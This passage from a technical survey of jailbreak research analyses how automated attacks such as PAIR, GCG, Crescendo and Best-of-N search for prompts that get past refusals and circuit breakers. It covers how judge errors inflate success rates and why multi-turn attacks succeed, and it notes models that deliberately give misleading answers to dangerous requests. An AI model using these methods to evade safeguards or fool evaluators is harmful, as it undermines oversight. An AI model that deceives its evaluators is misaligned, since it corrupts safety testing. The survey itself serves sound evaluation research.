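| Source of the attacks | Search of up to 100 attempts on the target | One generated dialogue per behaviour | Successful conversations by human testers |
| Earlier replies before flattening | Invented | Invented | Written by the target |
| Earlier replies after flattening | Kept as user text | Kept as user text | Removed |
| Targets | Four open models | Eight open and closed models | Four open and closed models |
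| Judge and threshold | GPT-OSS-120B, 4 out of 5 | GPT-4o, 5 out of 5 | GPT-4o, 0.25 out of 1 |
| Average change after flattening | −24 points | −4 points | −0.4 to +3.3 points, depending on the list format |

In all three experiments, the judge was also one of the targets. The thresholds differ too much to compare the sizes of the changes directly. But the only large drop comes from the only experiment whose attacks were found by searching in dialogue form on the same targets, which is what a selection effect would produce. None of the experiments rules out a real advantage for long invented dialogues.

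### An experiment that could decide

A fair test would run the same search twice, with the same attacker model, behaviours, judge and number of attempts. The first run would send every candidate as a dialogue and learn only from those results. The second would flatten every candidate before sending it. The tester would then convert the successful attacks from each run to the other format and send them again.

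The two explanations predict different results. Suppose the dialogue search succeeds on 95% of behaviours, but only 70% when its attacks are flattened. If selection causes the gap, a search over flattened prompts should also reach about 95%, and the attacks it finds should succeed less often when converted into dialogues. If the dialogue format causes the gap, that search might reach only 75%, and its attacks should keep working, or even work better, as dialogues.

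The text would have to stay the same in both formats, apart from the role labels. Chen and colleagues enforced this by comparing a digital fingerprint of each copy and discarding any mismatch. A further run could keep the user's messages but let the target write its own replies. This would separate the effect of labelling text as the target's own from the effect of the target actually writing it.

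An easier test could use the first dialogue for each behaviour from a normal ContextualJailbreak run. These dialogues are written before any feedback, so selection hasn't yet favoured either format. Sending all of them in both formats would show the effect of the labels directly. On a hard target, though, few would succeed in either format, so the test would need many more than 50 behaviours.

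## What loss values, judge scores and yes-or-no verdicts tell a search

A search can improve an attack only in ways that its feedback measures. GCG uses a loss, TAP mainly uses a score, GPTFuzzer uses a yes-or-no verdict, and PAIR relies partly on critiques that its attacker model writes. These signals require different access to the target and fail in different ways.

| Signal | What it reveals | What it needs | How it misleads |
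|---|---|---|---|
| Loss and gradient | Whether a change makes a chosen opening more likely, and roughly which tokens to try next | The target's weights | The opening can become likely while the rest of the reply is useless |
| Graded score | How close a reply came to success | The target's text and a judge | The judge can give partial credit to refusals, or full credit to text that only sounds harmful |
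| Yes-or-no verdict | Whether the attempt succeeded | The target's text and a judge | A near miss looks the same as a flat refusal, and one false "yes" can end the search |
| Written critique | What the reply lacked, and what to change | The target's text and a model that can write and use the critique | The critique can blame the wrong part of the prompt |

The signals also differ in how much they reveal per attempt. If an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, a correct yes-or-no verdict carries on average

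*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits of information. That is one bit when success and failure are equally likely, but only 0.011 bits when one attempt in 1,024 succeeds, because the tester could have guessed the "no". A score from 1 to 10 can carry up to 3.3 bits, but only if the replies are spread across the scale. When the target refuses every time and the judge always gives a 1, the score reveals no more than the verdict would.

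A critique can be more specific than any number. For example, it might suggest that the word "secret", rather than the question about birds, triggered the heron chatbot's refusal. But only an attacker model that can interpret text can use a critique, and the evidence that critiques help is mixed, since removing them hurt PAIR much more than it hurt TAP.

### When success needs several steps

Suppose the heron chatbot reveals its word only if a prompt gets five things right, such as the setting, the wording and the format of the answer. In each new attempt, each thing has a 0.25 probability of being right, independently of the others. The probability that all five are right is 0.25⁵, or 1 in 1,024, so a search whose only feedback is whether all five are right needs 1,024 attempts on average.

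Now suppose the judge reports each completed step, and the search keeps that step while it works on the next. Each step takes four attempts on average, so all five take 20. (If every attempt could try all the missing steps together, the average would be about 8.)

This roughly 50-fold gain assumes that the steps are independent, the search can keep its progress, and the judge detects that progress. The table shows how the average changes when these assumptions fail.

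| Situation | Average attempts |
|---|---|
| The judge reports only complete success | 1,024 |
| The judge reports every step, and the search keeps it | 20 |
| The judge misses half of the completed steps, and the search discards those | 40 |
| The judge also credits one failed step in ten, and the search restarts if the finished prompt doesn't work | 57 |
| Each attempt is as likely to undo the latest step as to complete the next | 60 |
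| The judge sees no progress until three steps are complete | 72 |
| One idea, with a probability of 0.25, completes all five steps | 4, with either signal |

False credit makes the search appear to finish after only 15 attempts, but 73% of the prompts it finishes contain at least one step that never worked.

PAIR and TAP can lose progress because their attacker model rewrites the whole prompt and may drop a phrase that was helping. Against any well-trained target, a search can also make progress that doesn't show in the replies, since refusals may look identical until most of the obstacles are gone. GCG has an advantage here because its loss can fall while the target's visible reply stays the same.

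The last row describes attacks that depend on a single good idea, such as asking the chatbot which bird is missing from a list. Trying more varied prompts might help find that idea, but a finer-grained score doesn't.

### How a search collects false successes

Suppose a judge has a false-positive rate of 2%, which means that it accepts one failed attempt in 50. If the target never actually fails and the judge's errors are independent, the probability of at least one false success in *N* attempts is

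1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*,

where *f* is the false-positive rate. For 100 attempts, this gives 87%. A search that made 100 attempts at each behaviour would therefore report an ASR of about 87% for a perfectly robust target.

Measured error rates are often higher than 2%. Yu and colleagues found a false-positive rate of 2.7% for GPTFuzzer's classifier and 8.2% for GPT-4 on the same replies. *ATTCK-R* (2026), which presents an attack that uses one judge both to steer conversations and to decide whether they succeeded, estimates its judge's rate at about 12%, with another 15% of real violations missed. The same formula gives these probabilities of a false success:

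| False-positive rate | Within 10 attempts | Within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 2.7% | 24% | 94% |
| 8.2% | 58% | Over 99.9% |
| 12% | 72% | Over 99.9% |

Real errors are not fully independent. If a judge always misclassified the same 2% of behaviours and never the others, the false ASR would stay at 2% however many attempts were made. Most judges probably fall between this case and full independence.

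When real successes are rare, even a judge with a low false-positive rate can accept more failures than successes. If 1% of attempts succeed and the judge accepts all of them, a false-positive rate of 2% means that only about a third of accepted attempts are real. At these rates, a search that stops at the first accepted attempt, like PAIR, will usually stop at a false one.

A search builds on attempts that the judge rated well, but this calculation assumes that the search draws attempts at random. When GPTFuzzer's classifier wrongly accepts a reply, the template that produced it joins the pool, and the program makes variations on it. If the template's style caused the error, the variations will probably cause the same error. The false-positive rate then rises during the search, so a rate measured beforehand on ordinary replies will be too low.

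*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested judges that grade answers to questions, rather than judges of harm, by giving them nearly empty replies. As a judge, GPT-4o accepted replies consisting only of punctuation, such as a colon, up to 35% of the time. A search rewarded by such a judge could settle on replies that have no content.

### Why searching harder can make the real result worse

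Researchers call this problem over-optimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it as the stage at which raising the stand-in score lowers the true one. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured when this happens in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model instead of human raters, who would have cost too much. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's preference labels, generated *n* replies to a prompt with a language model, and kept the reply that a small reward model scored highest.

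As *n* grew, the large model's score for the chosen reply rose and then fell. It followed the curve

*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*), where *d* = √(ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*).

Here *d* measures how far selection has moved the replies from the language model's usual ones, *α* sets the early improvement and *β* sets how soon it reverses. With invented values of *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25, the true score rises from 0.83 for the best of 10 replies to 1.00 for the best of 150, then falls to 0.81 for the best of 10,000, while the small model's score keeps rising.

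Random error alone would not produce this fall in quality. Suppose the judge's score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. True quality would then keep rising, on average by half as much as the score. For quality to fall, some replies must score highly because of features that make them worse.

These experiments used ordinary instructions and reward models, so the curve's exact shape may not apply to jailbreak judges. But the selection process is the same, and a search with 100 attempts per behaviour selects quite strongly.

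### Replies that comply but contain nothing useful

A judge that checks only for refusals can reward a search for prompts that draw useless replies. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a published 43% success rate for attacking GPT-4 with requests translated into Scots Gaelic. They found that the replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent. The example reply in the original paper had looked dangerous partly because it was cut short.

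Their own evaluator, StrongREJECT, has a language model decide whether the target refused, then rate how specific and how convincing its reply is. Each rating runs from 1 to 5, which the program rescales to between 0 and 1. The score is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. Suppose the heron chatbot cheerfully agrees to help, then writes only that its word is a lovely one. With ratings of 1 for specific and 2 for convincing, the reply scores 0.125. A check for refusal phrases would count it as a full success.

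To test the evaluator, the team collected 1,361 replies from four models under 17 kinds of jailbreak. Five people rated each reply, and the median became the reference score. The table shows the average gap between each evaluator's scores and the human scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. It also shows the correlation between each evaluator's ranking of the jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 and the human ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and −1 is the exact reverse.

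| Evaluator | Average bias | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Check for refusal phrases | +0.484 | −0.394 |
| PAIR's judging prompt | +0.152 | 0.249 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | −0.161 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT, rubric | +0.012 | 0.846 |
| StrongREJECT, fine-tuned small model | −0.023 | 0.900 |

The negative correlation for refusal phrases means that this check tended to rank the less useful jailbreaks higher. That is worse for a search than the bias, because a constant bias would not change the order of candidates.

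Souly and colleagues suggest that this happens because jailbreaks can damage the target's abilities while removing its refusals. To test this, they applied 37 jailbreaks to requests for Dolphin, a model without safety training that would have answered without them, and to 171 harmless exam questions for GPT-4o. In both tests, the jailbreaks that best prevented refusals in other models tended to produce worse answers.

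This pattern does not hold for every method, and the paper names PAIR among the attacks that remained effective. Still, it means that a search rewarded for avoiding refusals may find prompts that confuse the target instead of drawing out its knowledge.

False successes can still accumulate with a better evaluator. The StrongREJECT paper also reports that choosing the best of the 37 jailbreaks for each request gives average scores of 0.95 to 0.99 on three models. The same evaluator chose the best reply and scored it, so some of that result may come from selecting replies that it overrated.

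### Rewarding the whole answer in a gradient search

GCG's agreeing opening has a similar weakness. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, replaced it with a reward for complete replies. Let *R*(*r*) be a judge's estimate of the probability that reply *r* is harmful. The search looks for the suffix *c* that maximises the average reward over the replies the target might write:

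maximise E[*R*(*r*)], with *r* drawn from *p*(*r* | *c*).

Nobody can compute that average exactly, so the program uses up to four replies at a time. These are the agreeing opening with a continuation, the target's most likely reply, a random reply and a harmful reply from an earlier round, if the search has found one. REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning technique, gives each reply a weight equal to its reward minus the average reward of the others. The search then makes replies with positive weights more likely and the rest less likely.

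Suppose the program has three replies from the heron chatbot:

| Reply | Reward | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees to reveal the word, then declines | 0 | −0.45 |
| Refuses | 0 | −0.45 |
| Spells the word out in a riddle | 0.9 | +0.90 |

Ordinary GCG would keep pushing towards the first reply. This version pushes away from it and towards the riddle, which no tester had to think of beforehand. (The published method also adjusts the weights slightly, so that they still give a direction when all the rewards are equal.)

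On 200 HarmBench behaviours, the change raised GCG's success rate from 35% to 73% on Llama-3-8B, from 32% to 56% on Llama-2-7B and from 63% to 87% on Gemma-1.1-7B. It also raised the rate from 2% to 23% on a version of Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers, a defence that trains a model to produce incoherent text when it starts to comply with a harmful request. The paper's abstract gives this increase as 2% to 50%, but the 50% covers only behaviours on which the attack had already succeeded against the undefended model, and that search started from the harmful answers the undefended model had produced.

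Further tests on Llama-3-8B show where the improvement came from. Adding only a random reply to the agreeing opening had almost no effect. Success rose to 56% when the program could also keep a harmful reply it had found, and to 73% when it also included the target's most likely reply. Keeping a harmful reply works like keeping a completed step in the earlier example. In one run, a random reply was harmful in round 7, and by round 17 the target's most likely reply was harmful too.

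The choice among swaps mattered more than the gradient. Using the new reward to choose among random token swaps worked much better than ordinary GCG. Combining the old gradient with the new reward also worked well.

In practice, the reward was less finely graded than its formula implies, because the HarmBench judge nearly always returned a value close to 0 or 1. This gave the search little guidance, so Geisler and colleagues also had the judge score the first 20, 40 and 80 tokens of each reply. A harmful beginning could then raise the reward before the search produced a fully harmful reply.

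The same judge supplied the rewards and the final success rates for GCG, so over-optimisation against that judge could explain part of the gain. The team saw no systematic errors in a random sample of replies. They also tried the reward with another gradient method, projected gradient descent (PGD), using a different judge during the search. Success rates measured by the original judge still rose on all five models, though only from 17% to 22% on Llama-2-7B.

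### How well judges read the output of attacks

Developers usually test a judge on a fixed set of replies. A search gives it a different set, with many replies that it misjudged or nearly misjudged. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports human labels for 6,642 replies that the fine-tuned StrongREJECT evaluator had flagged as harmful. The replies came from five kinds of attack on four models. According to the paper's counts, people agreed with the evaluator in only 1,437 cases, or 22%, although the text swaps the percentages for agreement and disagreement.

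The team then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. Their average accuracy was only slightly better than guessing. The HarmBench classifier, which had agreed well with human judgments in the StrongREJECT tests, was right 45% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B's replies to direct requests.

The sample behind these figures excludes the many plain refusals that StrongREJECT's evaluator correctly rejected, and judges with similar weaknesses would tend to misjudge the replies it wrongly accepted. The figures therefore don't show that judges are wrong about half of all replies. But a search reports only the replies that its judge accepts, so the judge's accuracy on those replies matters most for the search's results.

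Best-of-N was the most affected attack. It tries up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of a request and counts a success if the judge accepts any reply. In one comparison, it had the highest reported attack success rate, but the lowest after the team multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its accepted replies that were actually harmful.

The human labels also showed no clear increase in harmfulness as the attacks progressed. That may be a sign of over-optimisation, but the later rounds could still have been useful. People saw only flagged replies, so an attack could have produced many more real successes in later rounds even if the share of flagged replies that were real successes stayed the same.

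The choice of judge can change both what a search finds and how many of its attempts count as successes. In *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026) ran several attacks on Qwen2-7B with three small language models as judges, using the same simple yes-or-no question for the final verdict each time. PAIR's reported success rate was 8%, 68% or 84%, depending on the judge. For I-GCG, a variant of GCG, it ranged from 6% to 88%. Each judge guided its own run, so these gaps reflect differences in both the search and the final verdict.

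In their alternative, one model reads only the reply and reconstructs the request it answers. Another writes five decoys that resemble the original request but ask for something different. A third call compares the reconstruction with each decoy and picks the one that matches the original request, or neither. The reply counts as a success if the reconstruction is picked in most of the comparisons. If the heron chatbot replied with an essay on marsh ecology, the reply would fail, because the reconstruction would be a request for that essay.

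This method narrowed I-GCG's range to between 36% and 48%. It almost never counted a refusal as a success, but it missed many real successes when the reply revealed too little about the request. For example, a chatbot that replied only "heron" would have given away its secret, but nobody could reconstruct the question from that word.

### Repeating a verdict and adding a second judge

Asking the same judge again tests its consistency but not its accuracy. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) required ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one. Reported success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points, and PAIR's fell from 96% to 80%. A borderline reply that a judge labels harmful half the time would pass this test about once in 1,000 tries.

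When the team removed the randomness from the judge's answers, the extra verdicts made no difference because they were identical to the first. The paper is inconsistent about whether more randomness raises or lowers reported success. *LatentBreak* (2025) cites the HarmBench judge's stable results across three random seeds as evidence of its reliability, but a judge that made the same mistakes every time would also give stable results.

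A different judge can catch some of these mistakes. In the example with a 2% false-positive rate, a search reports false successes on 87% of behaviours. If a second judge with the same error rate but independent errors checks each reported success once, that falls to 1.7% of behaviours.

Judges whose errors are independent are hard to find. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that when every other judge was wrong about a reply, the remaining one was usually wrong too. Three of the judges were right 51% to 59% of the time overall, but only 17% to 30% of the time on those replies. A useful second check therefore has to work differently from the first. A person can read what the search finds, or a program can test for a concrete result, as Hofer and colleagues did by checking whether an agent had really sent an email.

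The second judge's verdicts also have to stay out of the search. If the program continues whenever the second judge rejects a reply, the two judges act as one stricter judge, and the search can find replies that fool both. AutoRISE's three-judge vote can have the same problem, because it determines which edits the agent keeps.

### Is a graded score always better?

GPTFuzzer and Sequence of Context both work with yes-or-no verdicts, although the five-step example seems to favour graded scores. This works because GPTFuzzer starts from human-written templates and Sequence of Context from prepared messages, and both average their verdicts over many attempts. If 5% of attempts succeed, a search needs 20 attempts on average to get its first success, so finer feedback helps less.

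A graded score can also be worse than a verdict if its lower levels are mostly noise. Davis and colleagues tried the StrongREJECT rubric with their three small judges. Two of them gave generic refusals average scores of about 0.4, and the third gave them 0.11. Souly and colleagues had used GPT-4o-mini, which gave completely harmless replies an average of only 0.039. A search that keeps the highest-scoring candidates might keep a refusal scored 0.4 and discard a near miss scored 0.3.

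Higher judge scores can mislead too. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* found that some models answer dangerous requests with text that sounds harmful but is deliberately wrong or useless. A judge that rewards detail and confidence would score such a reply highly, and each revision could add detail without improving accuracy. A yes-or-no judge can also be fooled, but after a yes verdict the search gains nothing from polishing the reply.

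None of these studies varies only how fine-grained the feedback is. To do that, researchers would have to run the same search twice with the same judge, once with its full scores and once with the scores rounded to 0 or 1, and then have people check the attacks each run found.

A search can also combine a yes-or-no verdict with a graded score. ContextualJailbreak gives every clear refusal a 0 and grades only the other replies, which should keep meaningless differences between refusals from affecting the search.

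Repeating a yes-or-no test can also make it more reliable, though the result is still only yes or no. Monteuuis and colleagues had the search accept a prompt only if it worked ten times in a row, with a new reply from the target each time. This raised the final success rate, measured by their strict test of ten verdicts, by 12 to 30 percentage points over searches that accepted a prompt after one success. The experiment used few prompts, and checking each successful candidate took ten queries instead of one.

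## Do live conversations find failures that single messages miss?

The usual case for testing models in live conversation rests on three premises:

1. Whether a model refuses depends on the conversation so far.
2. Some of the states in which it fails are reachable only through its own earlier replies.
3. An attacker can steer a conversation into those states.

If all three premises hold, tests that send single messages miss real failures. The first premise is well supported. The second is too strong as stated, though a weaker version may support the conclusion equally well. The third is true, but it supports the conclusion only if a conversation also does better than the same number of fresh single messages, and few experiments have checked that.

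### How earlier turns change a refusal

In the Crescendo team's swear-word conversation, the same last message succeeded 17% of the time after one earlier message and 99.9% after two. Earlier refusals can also affect later replies. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) surveyed the professional testers they had hired to attack four defended models by hand. The testers reported that one model hardly ever recovered after a refusal and would then refuse harmless questions too.

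Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, looked for the cause inside the model. They studied Llama-3-8B and a version with circuit breakers. To build this defence, developers keep a frozen copy of the model and train a second copy on harmful exchanges. If *h* is the frozen copy's internal activation at some point in a harmful reply and *h′* is the trained copy's activation at the same point, training minimises

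max(0, cos(*h*, *h′*)).

The loss reaches zero when the two activations are at right angles. At that point the trained copy can no longer represent the harmful reply as the original model does, and it tends to produce gibberish instead. A second loss keeps the copy's activations on harmless exchanges close to the original model's.

Bullwinkel's team carried out five successful Crescendo attacks on the defended model by hand. They kept the final harmful reply fixed, varied how many of the preceding turns the model saw, and recorded its activations for each token of that reply. A small classifier then labelled each token harmful or harmless. They had trained the classifier on single exchanges, and it was over 99% accurate on new ones.

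The classifier labelled fewer tokens harmful as the model saw more of the conversation, and most of the drop usually came from adding one earlier turn. The harmful share rose sharply when the team replaced the conversation with a direct request for the same content. On this account, each message looks harmless in its context, so the model stays in a "benign" region and doesn't trigger the defence. For example, the heron chatbot's reply "heron" would look like a leak after a demand for the secret word, but like an ordinary move after three turns of a guessing game.

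The classifier was trained only on single exchanges, so it may be detecting some other difference, such as conversational style. Bullwinkel's team acknowledge this, and five conversations with two versions of one model are a small sample. But their account fits the behavioural results, and the first premise doesn't depend on it.

### Does the target have to write its own replies?

The same study contains the best evidence against the second premise. The team pasted each conversation, up to the final request, into one user message. The classifier's results were nearly identical, and the one-message version generally still worked. In these cases the model responded to the text regardless of who had written it. The *M2S* conversions to a single message also often preserved an attack's success, although success fell sharply in the ContextualJailbreak format test.

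In another test, the team stopped the model from attending to its own earlier replies while it processed the final one. In some conversations the harmful share rose, so the earlier replies had helped to make the final one look harmless. In others the share barely changed, so the user's messages seem to have been mostly responsible.

So the failing states in these examples can be reached without a live conversation. However, the attackers first needed a live conversation to get the text they pasted, so a weaker premise is more plausible: conversations lead to failing states that a search over single messages would be unlikely to find.

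Live conversations could find failures that single messages miss because the target has information that the attacker lacks. An attacker without the heron chatbot's secret word can't write an accurate clue to it, but the chatbot can, and the attacker's next message can build on that clue. The advantage would be smaller when the target's earlier replies contain only common knowledge, such as the history of a subject, because any competent attacker model could write those replies itself.

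### How far testers can steer a conversation

The strongest evidence that people can steer models into failure comes from the main experiment by Li, Han and colleagues. It used 240 HarmBench behaviours and four defences. Besides circuit breakers, these were latent adversarial training (LAT), which hardens a model by disturbing its internal activations during training; DERTA, which trains a model to refuse even partway through a reply; and Cygnet, a commercial model with its own circuit breakers. Up to three testers tried each behaviour, with 30 minutes each. The automated attacks were GCG, PAIR, GPTFuzzer and three others, all of which send single messages. These are the success rates in per cent:

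| Defence | Human testers | Six automated attacks combined | Best automated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 51.7 | 8.3 | 5.4 (PAIR) |
| LAT | 75.4 | 10.0 | 5.8 (PAIR) |
| DERTA | 87.9 | 68.3 | 35.0 (GCG) |
| Cygnet | 70.4 | 0 (from another paper) | 0 (from another paper) |

The paper's summary contrasts human success rates above 70% with single-digit rates for automated attacks. That contrast holds for LAT and Cygnet, but not for circuit breakers, against which people reached only 51.7%, or for DERTA, which was weak against automated attacks too. The 0% results for Cygnet come from its developers' paper, which may have used a different system prompt.

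The gap is still very large on three of the four defences, and the true gap is probably larger, because human successes had to pass more checks than automated ones. But the experiment changed the attacker as well as the number of turns. The human testers could read a reply, think of a new approach and start again. Most had tested at least three frontier models before release. They had a time limit but no query limit.

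The team published 537 of the successful conversations, which contain 2,912 messages. This dataset has become a common source of multi-turn attacks, but it can't be used to calculate a success rate because it leaves out the failures. In the HarmBench experiment, 91.6% of successes took more than one turn. That doesn't show that they needed more than one, since testers could use as many turns as they liked. Li, Han and colleagues suggest that future work restrict testers to a single turn, which would provide the control this experiment lacked.

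Bullwinkel's team supplied a different part of the comparison by running automated Crescendo against the circuit breaker model. It succeeded in 54.2% of attacks on ten objectives. Together, the two studies cover three of the four combinations for this defence:

| | Single messages | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Automated attacker | 8.3% (six methods combined) | 54.2% (Crescendo, ten other objectives) |
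| Human testers | Not tested | 51.7% |

The figures in the right-hand column are similar, which suggests that a high success rate against circuit breakers doesn't require human ingenuity. But the figures come from different objectives and judges, so their similarity is partly a coincidence.

Bullwinkel and colleagues compare their 54.2% with the 3.8% average that the developers of circuit breakers reported for a range of single-turn attacks. Those attacks used different behaviours and a different judge, and each Crescendo run could take up to ten turns and go back up to ten times. The team also found that the language models scoring the runs did not always apply its definition of success, so it carried out the five attacks for the internal analysis by hand. Some runs also seem to be missing from the published totals for individual objectives. With 20 attacks per objective, each rate should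 be a multiple of 5%, but the rates include 7.1% and 38.5%.

A comparison within the same experiment is more reliable. Circuit breakers, which had worked well against single-turn attacks in their developers' tests, lowered Crescendo's success rate only from 64.2% to 54.2%. Measuring how much of the defence's weakness here comes from the conversation would require a single-message attack on the same ten objectives, with the same judge and number of queries.

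Steering also works only if early progress in a conversation makes later success more likely. *Reject, Remember, Retry* (2026) tested this with an attacker that keeps a new turn only if it raises a risk score. Later success was two to five times as likely after early rises in the score, but further rises added little. Conversations that scored 80 to 100 without succeeding were usually less likely than average to succeed later. Some of the early effect may reflect easier behaviours, on which scores rise quickly and attacks succeed anyway. Once a turn has a very high score, this attacker also rejects nearly every later turn, because few can beat that score.

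### When training favours short attacks

If steering were essential, an attacker trained to hold conversations should do much better than one trained to send single messages. *David vs. Goliath* (Nellessen and Kachman, 2026) compared the two using a pair of AI agents. The operator agent had tools for tasks such as banking and email. The attacker agent had no tools and tried to persuade the operator to take actions it would normally refuse. An attack counted as a success only if the operator carried out the prohibited action, so the result did not depend on a judge's reading of a reply.

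On the hardest tasks, the single-turn attacker peaked at 73.1% during training and the multi-turn attacker at 77.4%. The difference of 4.3 percentage points equals fewer than two of the 41 tasks. Both attackers converged on short, forceful instructions rather than gradual persuasion. The single-turn attacker had a larger token limit but wrote messages of only about 70 tokens.

This comparison is among the cleanest available because both attackers had the same training and the same objective test of success. But the conversations had at most three turns, and a peak during training can be due to chance. The operator also had a job to do for whoever wrote to it and may respond to commands more readily than a chatbot would. The finding transferred unevenly across models, as the single-turn attacker succeeded 56.0% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash but hardly ever on GPT-5 Nano or Claude 3 Haiku.

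Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide a second, largely incidental comparison in *SEMA-Auto*. They trained an attacker model that reads each reply, writes the next message and decides when to stop. They varied how harmful a reply had to be to count as a success. With a threshold of 0.7, the attacker sent an average of 1.02 messages, so nearly every attack was a single message. With a threshold of 0.95, it sent 2.47. The final reward stayed between 0.919 and 0.937 across all the thresholds they tried, so the extra turns added little on the small Llama model used for training.

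Harder cases seem to need longer conversations. SEMA-Auto averaged 2.7 turns on Qwen2.5-3B and 6.3 on Gemini 3.5 Flash. Failed attacks inflate the second figure, because they tend to run to the ten-turn limit. But successful attacks also took more turns on harder behaviours, averaging 2.4 on behaviours the attacker could elicit from all six targets and up to 3.7 on those it could elicit from the fewest.

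SEMA, the earlier fixed-plan method from the same group, also did better with up to seven turns than with one, although the total length of its messages also grew. These results may mean that one good message is enough against an easy target, and that conversation starts to matter when the target resists single messages.

### What retries achieve without a conversation

A ten-turn conversation gives the attacker ten chances to get a harmful reply. If attempts are independent, a 10% chance of success per attempt becomes a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰), even if the attacker doesn't steer the conversation. The chance that a judge wrongly marks at least one reply as harmful grows in the same way. The resampling objection to multi-turn attacks is that much of their advantage could come from these extra chances.

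*AutoAdv* (2025) reports success rates of 86% for five-turn conversations and 35% for single-turn attacks, and attributes the difference to adaptation and the gradual weakening of the target's defences. If the 35% comes from one attempt per behaviour, at least one of five independent attempts would succeed 88% of the time (1 − 0.65⁵). *AutoAdv*'s explanation may be correct, but the two percentages can't establish it.

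Some papers also count a conversation as a success if any of its replies is harmful. The SEMA-Auto paper points out that this rule favours attackers that hold longer conversations, because more of their turns are judged. In its results, GOAT, an automated attacker that escalates over several turns, succeeded on an average of 17.6% of HarmBench behaviours across five targets when only the last reply counted, and on 63.0% when any of the first ten replies could count. On Llama-3.1-8B, the change of rule raised GOAT's success rate from 5.0% to 66.7%.

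But the formula for independent attempts usually overstates what retries achieve, because some behaviours are much harder to elicit than others. An average success rate of 10% could mean that attempts succeed 10% of the time on every behaviour, or that they always succeed on a tenth of the behaviours and never on the rest. Ten attempts per behaviour would raise the success rate to 65% in the first case and leave it at 10% in the second.

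Most real cases lie somewhere between these extremes. A method called SABER, from Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describes the spread with a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, *α* and *β*. The average chance of success is *α*/(*α* + *β*), and the probability that *N* attempts at a randomly chosen behaviour all fail is

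∏ (*β* + *j*) / (*α* + *β* + *j*), for *j* = 0, 1, …, *N* − 1.

With *α* = 0.2 and *β* = 1.8, the average chance of success is again 10%, but nearly half the behaviours have a chance below 1%. At least one of ten attempts then succeeds on 34% of behaviours, and at least one of 100 succeeds on 57%. If every behaviour had the same 10% chance, the figures would be 65% and almost 100%.

The spread also affects which method looks better. Another method with a 5% chance on every behaviour would succeed half as often with one attempt but more often with ten (40% against 34%). The SABER experiments found such a reversal on GPT-4.1-mini, where randomly altered requests at first succeeded less often than prompts from a trained attacker model, but had overtaken them by the fifteenth attempt. Conversations might therefore succeed more often than single messages when each method gets one attempt but less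 often when each gets ten, or the other way round.

This table compares some measured results with the formula for independent attempts. All figures are percentages. TRACE is the attacker from the earlier work on giving credit to individual turns.

| Attacker and target | One attempt | Ten attempts | Ten independent, equally likely attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEMA-Auto on GPT-5.4 | 53.5 | 91.8 | Over 99.9 |
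| SEMA-Auto on GPT-6 Astra | 38.4 | 74.2 | 99.2 |
| TRACE on GPT-6 Astra | 3.8 | 9.4 | 32.1 |
| Nellessen and Kachman's trained attacker on Qwen2.5-32B | 67.0 | 80.4 | Over 99.9 |
| The same attacker before training | 1.7 | 15.0 | 15.8 |

The first three rows come from the SEMA-Auto paper, which measured single attempts and sets of ten in separate runs. Only the last row comes close to the formula, because Nellessen and Kachman picked tasks on which the untrained attacker succeeded at most 6% of the time, so the chances were all similar. After training, the attacker succeeded almost every time on some tasks and rarely on others, where repeating the approach it used most helped little.

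Attempts also depend on each other when the attacker remembers earlier ones. An attacker that learns from refusals can improve with each attempt, even if it starts a new conversation every time, as PAIR does. Within one conversation, an earlier turn can help the next by supplying useful text or hurt it by provoking a refusal. Five real single-message attempts might therefore do better or worse than the 88% that the formula gives for *AutoAdv*. To find out whether 86% is impressive, a researcher would have to run those attempts with an attacker model that can read the earlier refusals.

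### More successes per query

Papers on multi-turn attacks often don't distinguish between three claims: that conversations produce more successes than single messages for the same number of queries, that they succeed on different behaviours, and that they are closer to real misuse. A result that supports one of these claims may not support the other two.

The human study can't support the claim about queries because nobody counted them. MultiBreak, a benchmark discussed below, can't support it either, because it compares a conversation of up to six turns with one message. *MT-JailBench* (2026) notes that a higher success rate may reflect a larger search budget.

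In tests by He and colleagues that roughly equalised calls to the target, the conversational method Crescendo reached 10.7% on GPT-OSS-20B, while PAIR, which sends single messages, reached at most 5%. But Crescendo also had a much stronger attacker model.

Single messages can also find more failures per query. On AdvBench, SEMA-Auto succeeded on 76.0% of behaviours against DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with an average of 3.0 turns, or about 25 successes per 100 queries. FlipAttack, a single-message method that scrambles the characters of a request, succeeded on only 30.4%, but that is about 30 successes per 100 queries. Repeating FlipAttack might not have found many more failures, because it applies a fixed transformation.

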